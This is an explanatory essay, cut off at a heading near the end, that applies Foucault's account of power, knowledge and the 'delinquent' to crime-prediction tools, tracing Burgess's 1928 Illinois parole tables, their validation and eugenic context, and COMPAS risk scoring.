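# Foucault's account of power and knowledge applied to crime-prediction tools

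## Foucault on how institutions turn lawbreakers into a type of person

Police forces, courts and prisons in many countries use statistical tools to estimate who is likely to break the law. Some tools score defendants before trial, and others list people for police attention. Critics of these tools often draw on the French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984). In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of the prison based mostly on French sources, Foucault argued that modern punishment introduced a new category of person, the delinquent. Officials and experts identify delinquents as criminal from their whole life and character, whereas only the act had mattered in law.

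This argument is part of a larger project. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003), Foucault reversed Immanuel Kant's search for what is necessary in things that seem accidental. He asked instead which apparently necessary things might be accidents of history, above all in the human sciences, the disciplines that study people. Criminology is one of them, and "the criminal type" is the sort of category he had in mind.

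### Power and knowledge

Power/knowledge is Foucault's term for the link between governing people and knowing about them. The two, he writes, "directly imply one another". Wherever some people direct the conduct of others, a field of knowledge about those others develops, which both depends on that relation and strengthens it. In his account of the hospital, doctors can compare patients only if the patients stay in known beds and follow a routine. The comparisons teach the doctors about disease, which gives them grounds for running the ward. A physician had to visit the Hôtel-Dieu in Paris daily from 1661, and by 1771 one lived there. As the visits grew longer and more regular, physicians gained authority over the religious staff and a steady supply of cases.

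Foucault uses "power" to describe arrangements among people that determine who can see whom, who writes the report, and who may change a punishment after reading it. He often makes the word the subject of a verb, as if power were an agent. Nobody owns such an arrangement outright, and the people under it can resist.

Foucault holds that power and knowledge imply one another, but not that they are the same thing. In a 1983 interview he remarked that if he had thought them identical, he would have had nothing to study. His view also allows that experts can learn truths inside an institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his history of clinical medicine is much milder than his history of psychiatry, presumably because medicine has a substantial core of objective truth. He treats crime as real too, writing that delinquency "has its roots in illegality". He even considers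 the criminal's "soul", his word for the character that judges and experts came to assess, to be real, because institutions keep acting on people in its name.

Foucault overreaches in one sentence of the book, where he writes that all knowledge presupposes power relations. That would include geometry, but his evidence comes from hospital wards, barracks, schools and prisons. It supports a narrower claim about the knowledge that institutions gather on the people they govern. A critic of crime prediction needs only the narrower claim.

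### Observation, the norm and the examination

Foucault calls the kind of control that produces such knowledge "discipline". It works on individuals through constant observation, comparison with a norm, and correction. The chapter that sets it out, *The means of correct training* (English translation 1977), begins with buildings. Planners of military camps fixed the gap between tents at two feet and faced the captains' tents towards their companies' streets, so that everyone was in someone's line of sight. At the École Militaire in Paris, the pupils slept in cells along a corridor, with officers' quarters at regular intervals, so that every ten pupils had an officer on each side. Each cell had a window onto the corridor, and the latrines had half-doors that let the supervisor see a pupil's head and legs. In parish schools, teachers appointed some pupils as "observers" to record who talked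 or left the bench, and others as "intendants" to watch the observers.

Institutions use this kind of observation to judge people. A law court decides whether an act is prohibited. Workshops, schools and armies ran small penal systems of their own, which punished lateness, inattention and incorrect posture, and also treated failure to reach a required level as an offence. Prussian infantry regulations prescribed severe treatment for a soldier who had not learnt to handle his rifle correctly, and a pupil who forgot the catechism had to learn it again, perhaps on his knees. Foucault calls this normalising judgement. It ranks people on a common scale, where the norm may be a minimum, an average to respect or an ideal to approach, and it marks off the abnormal at the far end.

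The examination combines observing a person with ranking them against others, and it records the result. The Brothers of the Christian Schools wanted to examine their pupils every day of the week. The École des Ponts et Chaussées, which trained engineers, held sixteen examinations a year from 1775. Pupils at these schools had to keep proving their skill, whereas a guild apprentice had proved his once, with a finished piece of work. Foucault thinks the teachers learnt as much from the examinations as the pupils did, and that constant examination of schoolchildren made pedagogy a science.

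All these examinations produced written records. Clerks in armies, hospitals and schools devised standard codes for describing a body, a symptom or a piece of conduct. Because the entries were standard, an administrator could combine those of many patients to work out an average, which could then become the norm for measuring the next patient. Foucault argues that knowledge of the individual and knowledge of the group came from the same records.

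Written accounts of individual lives were once a privilege of kings and heroes, but disciplinary institutions imposed them on children, patients and prisoners. The word "case" also changed meaning. For lawyers it had meant the circumstances of an act, but in these institutions it came to mean an individual to be described, compared and corrected. In *Opening Black Boxes is Not Enough*, which compares these practices with present-day data surveillance, Matzner (2017) adds that the norms and categories were never permanently fixed, since each round of examination informed the next. He also points out that the older institutions needed walls to keep their subjects available, while phones and databases now supply new records from almost anywhere.

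### From the offender to the delinquent

The prison brought these techniques into criminal justice. A court fixes a penalty for an act, but the French prison reformers of the 1830s and 1840s wanted imprisonment to change the prisoner, and the act was a poor guide to how to do that. In 1836, nearly all the directors of France's central prisons told a ministry that petty offenders were generally more vicious than people serving time for serious crimes. Charles Lucas, a leading reformer, concluded that treatment should follow the prisoner's morality as the staff observed it. The staff would then need authority to harden, soften or shorten a punishment after sentencing, and knowledge to justify each change. Officials made a system of "moral accounting" compulsory. Every prison had to keep the same kind of report on each inmate, in which the chaplain, the instructor and the head of the prison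 or its chief warder recorded what they had observed.

According to Foucault, the court hands over an offender, a person responsible for an act, but the prison staff need to work on a person with habits, tendencies and a past. They assemble this person from a biography. Lucas wanted this biographical inquiry to cover psychology, social position and upbringing. Foucault writes that the biography "establishes the 'criminal' as existing before the crime". If the person's life explains the act, then the act is only a symptom of a criminality that was already there.

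Explaining a theft by the thief's poverty or temperament makes him seem less to blame, which can soften his punishment. Foucault argues that it can also lead to stricter measures, because the cause that lessens his responsibility is still at work inside him after the trial and makes him look more dangerous.

Once prison staff had convicts' biographies, they could use them to sort convicts into types. Guillaume Ferrus, a physician who wrote on prisons around 1850, divided convicts into the intelligent but perverted, the passive and easily led, and the incapable. He prescribed isolation day and night for the intelligent, who were to wear a light mask of metal netting whenever they had to come near one another. The passive could work together by day, and the incapable needed small groups and rigid surveillance. Ferrus did not base any of this on what the convict had done. He also insisted that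 criminals as a class were not mad, which separated the new expertise from medicine as well as from law.

Much of this evidence consists of plans. Lucas and Ferrus wrote about what prisons ought to do, and a compulsory form does not prove that a governor filled it in carefully or acted on it. The documents do show that by the mid-nineteenth century, people who ran and inspected French prisons wanted a life history for each prisoner and a classification based on it.

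### Whether prison makes the delinquency it punishes

Foucault means two things when he says that the prison "fabricated" delinquents. The first is the change of category just described. The second is that prison turns occasional lawbreakers into habitual ones, a claim he takes from critics who were making it by the 1820s and 1830s. According to these critics, prisoners who suffered arbitrary treatment stopped believing in their own guilt, and first offenders learned the trade from experienced thieves. A father's imprisonment left his family destitute. After release, former prisoners had to carry a passport that mentioned their sentence, and the police could confine them to one town.

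A gilder in Rouen who had served a sentence for theft told a court how this last rule had affected him. No employer would hire a former convict, and the police refused to let him look for work elsewhere. The town hall found him eight days' labour in the cemeteries at fourteen sous a day, but he ate more than two pounds of bread a day at five sous a pound. He fell in with another pauper and stole again.

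The figures Foucault cites are weaker evidence than the story. In France, 1,486 of the 7,223 people convicted of serious crimes in 1835 had earlier convictions (about 21 per cent), as did 1,821 of 7,195 in 1844 (about 25 per cent). These figures don't show how much of the reoffending was due to prison and how much to what people were like when they arrived. Foucault also reports that from about 1833 the French authorities were using individual record cards to track offenders. Better records would raise the count of known reoffenders even if behaviour had not changed.

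Critics had called the prison a failure from the start, yet for a century and a half the proposed remedy was a better prison. A French commission of 1945 restated the principles of the 1840s almost word for word. Foucault therefore takes a controversial step and asks what purpose the failure serves. He suggests that prison separates a small, known and closely supervised group of lawbreakers from the much wider lawbreaking of the poor, which in the decades after the Revolution included machine-breaking, illegal workers' associations and refusal to pay taxes. He calls the wider lawbreaking "illegality" and the isolated part "delinquency". Delinquents were politically harmless and often useful. The Paris police drew nearly all their informers from former delinquents, and one former convict, Eugène-François Vidocq, became a chief of police. Governments recruited others to act against strikers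 and rioters.

David Garland, a sociologist of punishment, objected that Foucault infers a purpose from an effect. According to Bruzzone's *Each Punishment Should Be a Fable* (2019), Garland complained that readers have to accept without proof that the creation of a criminal class became a "deliberate" part of a political strategy. Some people gained from the prison's failures, but that does not show that anyone kept the prison for that reason. Garland also thought Foucault reduced punishment to an instrument of control and left no room for what a community expresses when it punishes.

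Defenders have answered in more than one way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* says that, in his conception of power, strategies have intentions of their own, above those of the individuals who take part. This fits the text, but an intention that no person holds is hard to test. Bruzzone thinks the complaint is less worrying in light of *The Punitive Society*, Foucault's lectures of 1972–73, which describe how the criminal came to count as a "social enemy". The lectures were published long after Garland wrote.

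A better reply is that an arrangement can last because its side effects suit the people who could end it, even if none of them planned those effects. Foucault's evidence on informers and strike-breakers shows that the authorities used delinquents. It does not show that this usefulness, rather than habit or the lack of any alternative, kept the prisons open, and Foucault himself notes that the only alternative France seriously considered was deportation. He rightly calls the idea a "hypothesis", and the argument about categories and files does not depend on it.

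Historians have also disputed Foucault's dates. He presents the move from public torture to the prison as a fairly rapid change between about 1760 and 1840. Pieter Spierenburg, a Dutch historian, argued in *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984) that public executions declined over a much longer period and that confinement began well before the change Foucault describes. Garland, in *Punishment and Welfare* (1985), dated the arrival of individual assessment and treatment in Britain to the two decades before the First World War. Some of Foucault's own figures support the critics. The Parlement of Flanders passed 39 death sentences out of 260 in the 1720s, or 15 per cent, but only 26 out of 500 in the 1780s, about 5 per cent, before the Revolution and its penal codes. At the Châtelet court in Paris, banishment made up more than half of all sentences between 1755 and 1785. But the decline of public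 executions is a separate matter from the rise of files on offenders, and Foucault's best documents on those files date from the 1830s and 1840s. If Garland is right about Britain, the delinquent appeared at different times in different countries, which weakens Foucault's picture of a single break but leaves his account of how a file makes a type of person largely intact.

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking gave a more testable account of how institutions make kinds of people, which he called the looping effect. People who learn how others classify them may change how they see themselves and behave, and the change can make the classification out of date, so that experts have to revise it. Quarks, by contrast, behave the same way however physicists classify them. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the United States, patients reported more and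 more personalities, and clinicians changed their description of the disorder to match.

The gilder of Rouen illustrates only part of such a loop. The label kept him from honest work and he went back to theft. But in his account he talks more about hunger than about any new idea of himself, and nobody revised the category because of him. To show a full looping effect, a researcher needs evidence that the classification changed the people it was applied to and that those changes then altered the classification.

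### The dangerous individual

Foucault found the same figure in the courtroom. Under article 64 of the French penal code of 1810, an act committed in a state of insanity was not a crime, so a defendant could not be both guilty and mad. Ordinary courts soon ignored this rule and treated some defendants as both. From 1832 the law let courts reduce a sentence for attenuating circumstances, which made it possible to recognize degrees of abnormality. By 1958 psychiatric experts were asked whether the defendant was a danger to society, whether punishment could affect him, and whether he was curable. None of these questions concerned his state of mind at the time of the act.

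In 1975 Foucault gave a course called *Abnormal* at the Collège de France. The Collège de France's *The Abnormals* describes the course's subject as the "dangerous" individuals whom the nineteenth century called abnormal, and Harcourt, in *Foucault 5/13*, reads the course as a turn from the mechanisms of discipline to its normalising effects. The opening lecture, on 8 January, dealt with psychiatric reports to criminal courts. De Laat (2019), in *The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms*, summarises the argument. The expert gives the court a "double" of the offence, an account of the defendant's earlier faults and oddities that broke no law but resemble the crime. The judge then bases the sentence partly on this account. In Foucault's words, the expert shows that the individual "already resembles his crime before he has committed it". Macmillan's outline of the course places the dangerous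 individual in the following week's lecture.

Critics of crime prediction often quote that phrase, and de Laat thinks some of them are too quick to treat the psychiatric report as an early form of forecasting. Foucault's experts assumed that the accused had committed the crime and looked for earlier signs of it, which anyone can find once they know the outcome. A forecaster has to start with many people, most of them innocent, and pick out the few who will commit a crime. The experts also offered causes, whereas a modern statistical model uses any fact that correlates with the outcome, whether or not it explains anything.

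Foucault closed part of this gap in a 1978 essay on the "dangerous individual" in nineteenth-century legal psychiatry. He argued that psychiatrists first entered the criminal courts to explain a few horrifying murders that had no motive, and that their questions later spread to ordinary offenders. He traced the next step to the civil law of accidents. Factories and railways injured people even when nobody was at fault, so lawyers developed a form of liability based on the risk an activity creates. Penal theorists could then similarly treat the criminal as a risk that society may reduce by confinement, treatment or supervision without first deciding how much he was to blame. That idea is much closer to a risk score than the psychiatrist's portrait is, although Foucault's evidence for it comes from legal theory and he did not have a statistical instrument in mind.

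### Norms set in advance and norms taken from measurement

Foucault discussed the statistical side in his 1978 lectures, *Security, Territory, Population*. He distinguished two operations that *Discipline and Punish* had covered with the single word "normalise". In normation, someone first sets a norm, then trains and sorts people to fit it, as a drill sergeant does with recruits. In normalisation, officials first measure how something is distributed in a population, then use the measurements to decide what is normal.

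Foucault's example was smallpox in the eighteenth century. The older response was to separate the sick from the healthy and try to cure every patient. In the newer one, officials compared the disease's toll by age, occupation and place, found the groups with the worst figures, and used inoculation to bring those figures closer to the general level. Because the general level was the target, they did not have to decide beforehand what a healthy rate was. De Laat cites the lecture's figures of a two-in-three chance of catching smallpox for newborns and one in eight for the whole population. The two may not measure quite the same thing, since one in eight was also a common estimate of the risk of dying once infected.

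Crime prediction combines the two operations. De Laat, who disputes the view that risk management has replaced discipline, stresses that the institution sets the norm before any calculation starts, as when a bank defines a bad borrower or a court defines a breach of bail. In that respect, prediction is normation. But whether a defendant counts as "high risk" depends on a measured distribution of how thousands of other people behaved.

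### How a risk assessment tool is built

A risk assessment tool turns facts about a person into a score for how likely a future event is. Kilis, Gundhus and Galis (2025), in *Prediction*, list the main uses in criminal justice: estimating before trial whether a defendant will endanger the public or fail to appear in court, informing the sentence, predicting reoffending, and setting a prisoner's security level. The method is actuarial, meaning that the builder, like an insurer, predicts from what happened to groups of similar people in the past.

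The builder starts with records, such as the ages, earlier convictions and employment of 10,000 people whom a prison system released some years ago. These records hold only what some clerk or officer had a reason to write down. Kilis and colleagues stress that a database's purpose shapes the patterns an analyst can later find in it.

Next the builder chooses a target variable, the recorded outcome that the tool will learn to predict. Agencies would like to predict crime, but much crime goes unnoticed. Rearrest within two years is recorded, so it often serves as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe. The two can differ widely. Some people offend and are never arrested, and the police arrest others who have done nothing. How often an offence leads to an arrest also depends on where officers patrol.

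The builder then looks for combinations of facts that were associated with rearrest. A simple tool turns these into a table of points that an official can add up by hand. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors on the old files. A model can fit those files too closely and then fail on new people, so builders commonly train it on about 80 per cent of the records and test it on the rest. The finished model gives each new person a score. A score of 30 per cent means that about 30 in 100 people with similar records were rearrested, but it doesn't show whether this person will be.

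To act on scores, an agency usually needs a cut-off above which it treats people as high risk. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people released are rearrested within two years, so the base rate, the share of the group with the predicted outcome, is 20 per cent. The tool puts 250 people above the cut-off, and 100 of them are rearrested, so it correctly flags half of the 200 and wrongly flags 150 other people. If the agency lowers the cut-off, the tool will flag more of the people who are later rearrested, but also more of those who are not.

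Rare outcomes make this much harder. Suppose the tool predicts rearrest for a serious violent crime, which happens to only 20 of the 1,000 people. If it still flags half of those 20, and still wrongly flags the same proportion of everyone else as before, it flags 194 people, of whom 10 are later rearrested for such a crime and 184 are not.

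## Parole prediction tables in Illinois from 1928

The prison staff in Foucault's account sorted convicts into types by reading their life histories. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, used life histories to give numerical scores to men who had left prison on parole (supervised release before the end of a sentence). He then worked out how often men with similar scores had broken their parole conditions. Illinois adopted his method within a few years, and no other American state used a tool of this kind until the 1960s.

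### Sentences without a fixed end

Parole mattered in Illinois because courts passed indeterminate sentences. The law set wide limits, and a parole board decided when the prisoner was released. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace the practice to the early nineteenth-century Australian penal colonies, where administrators used the hope of early release to make convicts work. American reformatories adopted it and also aimed to change the prisoner's character. By the 1920s the seriousness of an offence had little to do with how long someone served. The board considered what type of criminal a prisoner was and whether he had reformed, much as the French prison reformers of the 1830s had wanted. In *The People of the State of Illinois vs. Frank Krueger* (1921), the state's supreme court upheld the system against a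 challenge under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution.

Minnesota paroled about a third of the men in its prison and reformatory. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, wrote that the parole board there, like those in other states, relied on "common sense judgments" to choose them. In Illinois, prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape in 1926, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had traded parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of independent experts, and Burgess wrote his study for its report.

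In 1923 Sam Warner, a professor at the University of Oregon, compared men who had kept their parole from the Massachusetts Reformatory with men who had broken it. He concluded that none of the sixty-odd facts in the parole board's files would improve its decisions. Hornell Hart, a little-known researcher on child welfare in Iowa, replied the same year that the board could halve the violation rate with those same facts. He proposed combining them into a "prognostic score" for each prisoner and looking up how earlier men with that score had behaved.

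### How Burgess scored a prisoner

Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Burgess sorted the men by 21 factors and calculated the violation rate of each subgroup. For example, if men with regular work records had violated parole less often than the whole group, every man with such a record got one point. A man could score up to 21, and higher scores predicted a better chance of keeping parole. Each factor counted equally, however well it separated the men who kept parole from those who broke it.

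Court and prison papers supplied some factors, including the offence, the number of accomplices, age, marital status, previous record, months served, punishments in prison, and whether the judge or prosecutor had recommended leniency. Other factors depended on someone's opinion of the man. Stevenson and Cox list "mental age", a psychiatric personality type, a "criminal type" such as occasional or habitual offender, and a "social type" such as hobo, ne'er-do-well or gangster. Race or nationality was also a factor, as was neighbourhood. Burgess's notes divide neighbourhoods into nine categories, two of them expressly for Black districts.

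Clark Tibbitts, who had done much of the fieldwork, built his own table in 1931 for the reformatory at Pontiac. *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross 2008) reports that this table also included the categories of hobo, ne'er-do-well and gangster. Tibbitts gave prisoners "white marks" and "black marks", and a man got one black mark for being Black and another for coming from a Black neighbourhood.

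After Illinois adopted the method, sociologists on the prison staff assigned the social types. Hakeem, one of these sociologists, described the procedure in *Glueck Method of Parole Prediction Applied to 1,861 Cases of Burglars* (1945). They read a man's entire case history and put him into one of six types, which by then were "farmer", "inadequate", "marginal", "maladjusted", "floater and ne'er-do-well" and "drug addict or drunkard". Anyone who had grown up on a farm and done farm work for most of his adult life was a farmer, even if his traits fitted another type. An "inadequate" man had steady work but could not cope with minor crises. Hakeem conceded that the definitions were loose and that criticism of the factor had some merit.

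The target variable also depended on officials. Burgess counted recorded parole violations, which he divided into major violations, meaning new crimes, and minor ones, such as leaving the state or riding in a car without permission, or failing to send in a monthly report.

### What the table predicted

Burgess published a table for 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet. The numbers of violators below follow from his group sizes and percentages.

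| Points | Men | Violators | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 285 | 28.5% |

The violation rate rises with every step down the table. A parole board could learn most from the top, where only 4 of the 208 men with 14 points or more broke their parole.

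Predicting what each man would do was harder. A prediction that nobody would violate parole would be wrong 285 times. Using the table to predict violation reduces the errors only in the bottom two groups, where more than half the men violated. Those groups contain 110 men, of whom 76 violated, so predicting violation for all of them is wrong for 34 of them. It also misses the 209 violators in the other groups, for a total of 243 errors, about 15 per cent fewer than 285. Most of the missed violators had 7 to 9 points, but 161 of the 287 men in that group kept their parole, so predicting violation for the whole group would add errors.

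This count treats every error as equally bad, but a parole board might not. If the board had released only the men with 10 points or more, it would have released 603 men, of whom 83 violated parole. That is about 14 per cent, half the overall rate and about what Hart had promised for Massachusetts. But the board would have kept the other 397 men in prison, including 195 who completed parole without a violation. Some of the violations it prevented would have been minor, since about two in five of all 285 violations were.

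All these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess calculated the rates for the same men whose records he had used to decide which subgroups earned a point. A fair test would use men whose records had played no part in that decision.

### How the tables held up

Sanders, who worked with federal prisoners, ran such a test in 1935. He built a table from 5,683 men released in the year to June 1934, and the violation rates rose steadily from the best scores to the worst. He then scored 2,838 men released in the next six months, and the pattern became erratic. Vold randomly split 1,192 Minnesota cases in half and found that men with the same score had somewhat different violation rates in each half, purely by chance. He also gave more weight to the factors that predicted best, but this ranked the men in almost the same order as Burgess's equal points.

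Illinois drew up a new table in 1938 from 9,000 cases. When Hakeem compared it with the records of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, he found that they had violated parole less often than the table predicted, by about 13 per cent on average, and that this held across the whole range of scores. Lloyd Ohlin, a sociologist in the Illinois prison service, found the same pattern among 8,013 men paroled between 1936 and 1944, and devised a way to correct the table each year using the latest results. He also showed that 12 factors predicted as well as Burgess's 21, and the state prison changed to the shorter list. In 1949, Ohlin and a colleague, Otis Dudley Duncan, examined 22 published tables. On average these made 16 per cent fewer errors than predicting the most common outcome for everyone, so Burgess's 15 per cent was typical.

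The fall in violations matters for the Foucauldian reading because, if men with the same score behaved better in 1940 than in 1930, the score cannot have measured a fixed amount of criminality in each man. Schuessler attributed the change to social conditions that make life on parole easier or harder. Still, Hakeem could expose the mistake only because the table gave definite figures. Neither Ferrus's three types of French convict nor a parole board's common sense provides such figures. The best defence of the tables is that critics could check them and their makers could correct them.

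Even the loosely defined labels had some predictive value. Hakeem's 1945 study covered 1,861 white burglars, most of whom had received a "psychiatric prognosis" from prison experts after admission. Of the men with an unfavourable prognosis, 73 per cent later violated parole, compared with 27 per cent of those with a favourable one. Among 23 factors, the prognosis had the strongest relationship with the outcome. Social type came next, slightly ahead of previous record and work record. Hakeem's figures do not show why the experts' judgements predicted violations. The experts may have noticed something real about these men, or they may have added little to the work and previous records they had read before judging them. Parole officers who knew of a bad prognosis may also have watched the man more closely and caught him more often.

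### What the score did to prisoners

From about 1933, Illinois employed sociologists to score every male prisoner due to appear before the parole board. The board considered the score but made the decision itself. The validation studies measured how well the tables predicted. They do not show how many men stayed in prison because of a low score, or whether a low score changed how a man saw himself, so nobody can say whether the tables produced a looping effect.

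Laune (1935), the first of the prison actuaries, noticed in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* that nearly all of Burgess's factors described a man's past. He wrote that anyone who fully believed the score would have to infer that prison could not change a man's conduct. The indeterminate sentence was supposed to end when the prisoner had reformed, yet the state had adopted a score in which reform counted for almost nothing. This closely matches Foucault's account of the delinquent, whose life history matters more than anything he does.

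Laune also wanted to measure attitudes, so he had two prisoners independently rate how well 150 fellow inmates would do on parole. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.58 with Burgess's scores. Laune decided that "parolability" must exist, as he thought intelligence did, and that he could measure it. Two of the prisoners then argued over each case. One had marked a man down because he despised anybody whose hat cost less than ten dollars. From these arguments they drew up a list of 42 factors, including family ties and love of clothes.

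By 1950 Ohlin and Richard Lawrence could find out what had happened to 110 of the 150 men. The prisoners' hunches had been slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither had been much more accurate than predicting from the overall violation rate. Prisoners and sociologists shared an idea of what a bad risk looked like, and Laune had mistaken their agreement for evidence that the idea was correct. Foucault's critique fits this episode better than it fits the Joliet table, which at least started from what men had done on parole.

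### Eugenics or individual punishment

Historians disagree about the thinking behind the tables. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that they grew out of the effort to fit punishment to the individual. As Gross summarises his case, the sociologists wanted to identify the particular man who would offend again, not to replace individuals with averages, and they thought risk factors would help them find him.

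Stevenson and Cox think this leaves out the origin of the idea of the risky individual, which they trace to eugenic criminology. That school held that most crime came from people with inherited defects. Its supporters wanted to release normal offenders quickly and confine the rest indefinitely, partly to stop them having children. Hart's father, an official of the Russell Sage Foundation, had proposed in 1913 that prisons set up permanent colonies for inmates he considered "feeble-minded". On this view, the score was a way to tell the two groups apart.

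The evidence is strongest for Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple at Harvard who developed a prediction table at about the same time as Burgess. They followed some 500 men released from the Massachusetts Reformatory and reported that about 80 per cent had failed, counting some non-criminal conduct as failure. Their table used six factors, which did not include race, and gave more weight to the better predictors. Three factors concerned the offence and criminal record, two concerned work habits, and one concerned mental abnormality. Sheldon Glueck wanted a tribunal of psychiatrists and other experts to replace the judge at sentencing, with power to hold dangerous people for life if necessary. In a later study of 500 women, the couple recommended sterilisation as well as confinement to prevent "irresponsible breeding".

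The evidence about Burgess is less direct. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he wrote with his colleague Robert Park reprinted advice on preventing "defectives" from having children. His parole study opens by contrasting a hardened criminal with a widow's son who yielded to temptation, although he adds that most prisoners fall between the two. But he was best known for attributing crime to conditions in poor city districts, and Stevenson and Cox accept that he generally did not endorse hereditary explanations in print. They think he left biology to other disciplines.

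Burgess's membership shows what he believed, but not how much those beliefs shaped the scores. In Hakeem's study of burglars, which offers a partial check, the factors closest to a theory of heredity predicted poorly. His measure of association, where 0 means no relationship, was 0.15 for intelligence rating and 0.08 for parents' birthplace, compared with 0.27 for both work record and previous convictions. Hakeem left the two weak factors out of his final table. Eugenic ideas therefore contributed little directly to a table's predictive success among white burglars, though they may have influenced the experts' prognoses. Hakeem had excluded Black prisoners, so his results cannot settle the question of race.

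Harcourt argues that the problem with racial profiling is the profiling, not race. Gross objects that the scholars who built the tables were also developing theories of race, and that most early models used race as a factor. Gross's own evidence also shows that race could decide parole without any table. In Alabama in 1940, nearly twice as many Black as white prisoners received parole, because white employers wanted farm hands and servants.

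The two histories are compatible. Followers of Cesare Lombroso, the Italian criminologist who believed in born criminals, were among the strongest advocates of fitting punishment to the person. Harcourt explains why parole boards wanted to know about individuals, and Stevenson and Cox explain some of what the experts expected to find. Stevenson and Cox also say that a tool's bad origins do not automatically discredit it. A critic of today's scores has to show that the old assumptions still affect them.

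### From the prisoner's biography to a prediction

Burgess's table is also relevant to a dispute between two readers of Foucault. Matzner calls it "a rather small step" from explaining a crime by the criminal's biography to predicting crimes from biographies. De Laat replies that it takes several steps: reasoning forwards, collecting data on people who did not offend, and using associations instead of causes. He has the computer methods of recent decades in mind, but Burgess had already done much of this with paper records by 1928.

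Burgess compared facts about paroled men with what they did later, and Illinois then applied the resulting rates to prisoners whose future nobody knew. He built the table after the men's paroles had ended, so anyone who then assigned a label that required judgement, such as "gangster", could have been influenced by knowing how the man had turned out. The psychiatric prognoses in Hakeem's study avoid this problem because the experts made them before release.

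Burgess's table relies on the 715 Joliet men who kept their parole as much as on the 285 who did not. A psychiatrist explaining a murder to a court, by contrast, had no need to ask how many peaceful people had a childhood like the murderer's. However, the table included only convicted men whom the parole board had released. Burgess had no outcomes for the prisoners it refused, so he could not test whether they would have kept their parole.

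Burgess only partly set causes aside. He gave a point for belonging to a subgroup with a low violation rate, whether or not anyone could explain the rate, and Schuessler describes the method as "indifferent to the nature of the data". Yet Burgess called his study *Factors Determining Success or Failure on Parole*, which implies causes, and he chose what to count from existing theories about criminals. He kept the expert's description of the delinquent and scored it as a point or no point. De Laat is right that this took more than reversing the direction of the argument, since someone had to collect outcomes and compare rates, but it did not require machine learning.

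Burgess's table could not predict a first offence, because it covered only people who had been convicted. The Gluecks tried to do this next. In a study published in 1950, they compared delinquent boys with non-delinquent boys and built tables from family life, psychiatric traits and the Rorschach inkblot test. The delinquents were often adventurous and assertive, while many of the others were timid. In 1952 the couple took out a full-page newspaper advertisement announcing that future thieves and murderers could "be Spotted in our Kindergartens". At least a handful of American schools used their tool to pick out children for extra supervision and guidance. Later evaluations found that the tool had some power to predict delinquency, but that the help that followed mostly failed to prevent it.

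## COMPAS and the scoring of a criminal personality

The best-known successor to Burgess's table is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The American company Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it in the late 1990s for courts, jails, prisons, and probation and parole agencies. Staff use it to estimate how likely a person is to break the law again, as Illinois did with its tables. They also use it to describe the person's character, family and way of life, and the software assigns most people to a type.

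### From answers to a score

For a COMPAS assessment, staff take arrests, convictions and past failures on probation from official records, then ask the person about friends, money, schooling, housing and feelings. According to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a question-and-answer document for interested agencies, people can fill in the questionnaire alone, answer a scripted interview or take part in a "guided discussion". The assessment takes between ten minutes and an hour. Some items record the interviewer's opinion, such as whether the person is a suspected gang member. The software also flags people who may be lying, for instance because they say they never feel unhappy or angry, and people who seem to be "attempting to avoid being self-revealing".

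Northpointe's manual for staff, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), divides the results into risk scales and need scales. The risk scales predict new offences, new violent offences and, before trial, failure to appear in court or a new felony arrest. The need scales describe problems that a probation officer might work on, such as drug use, poverty or criminal friends.

The violence score is a weighted sum of five things: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with education and work, and past failures under supervision. People who are older, or who were older at their first arrest, score lower. In the guide's example, a man of 51 with several arrests for assault is low risk because he was first arrested at 33, has a good work record and has never broken the terms of his supervision. If he were 25 and had been 16 at his first arrest, he would be high risk.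 Northpointe compares this to car insurance, where a young man with poor credit can count as high risk even if he has never had an accident.

The violence score leaves out the current offence because Northpointe's researchers found that it did not help predict later violence. The French prison directors of 1836 also thought the offence a poor guide to the prisoner. Northpointe reached its conclusion by comparing records with outcomes, and it lets staff consider the offence when they overrule a score. Still, the score closely fits Foucault's distinction between offender and delinquent, since it depends on a person's life before the offence.

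The software then turns each raw score into a rank from 1 to 10, called a decile, by comparing it with the scores of a norm group. Northpointe drew this group from over 30,000 assessments made between January 2004 and November 2005 in prisons, jails, and parole and probation agencies across the United States. The combined group in the guide has 7,381 members. A person in decile 4 scored higher than about 30 per cent of them and lower than about 60 per cent. On the risk scales, deciles 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

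A decile ranks a person against a norm group, so it is not a probability. Northpointe warns that if the norm group were unusually violent, a low decile would not mean a low risk of violence. Agencies can choose among eight norm groups and move the cut-offs. The company has found that rural agencies tolerate less risk than urban ones, so a rural county might count people as high risk for violence from decile 7, while a city might start at 9. Northpointe's researchers wrote the questions and chose the outcome to predict, but local officials decide who is "high risk".

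### Three scales that describe a criminal

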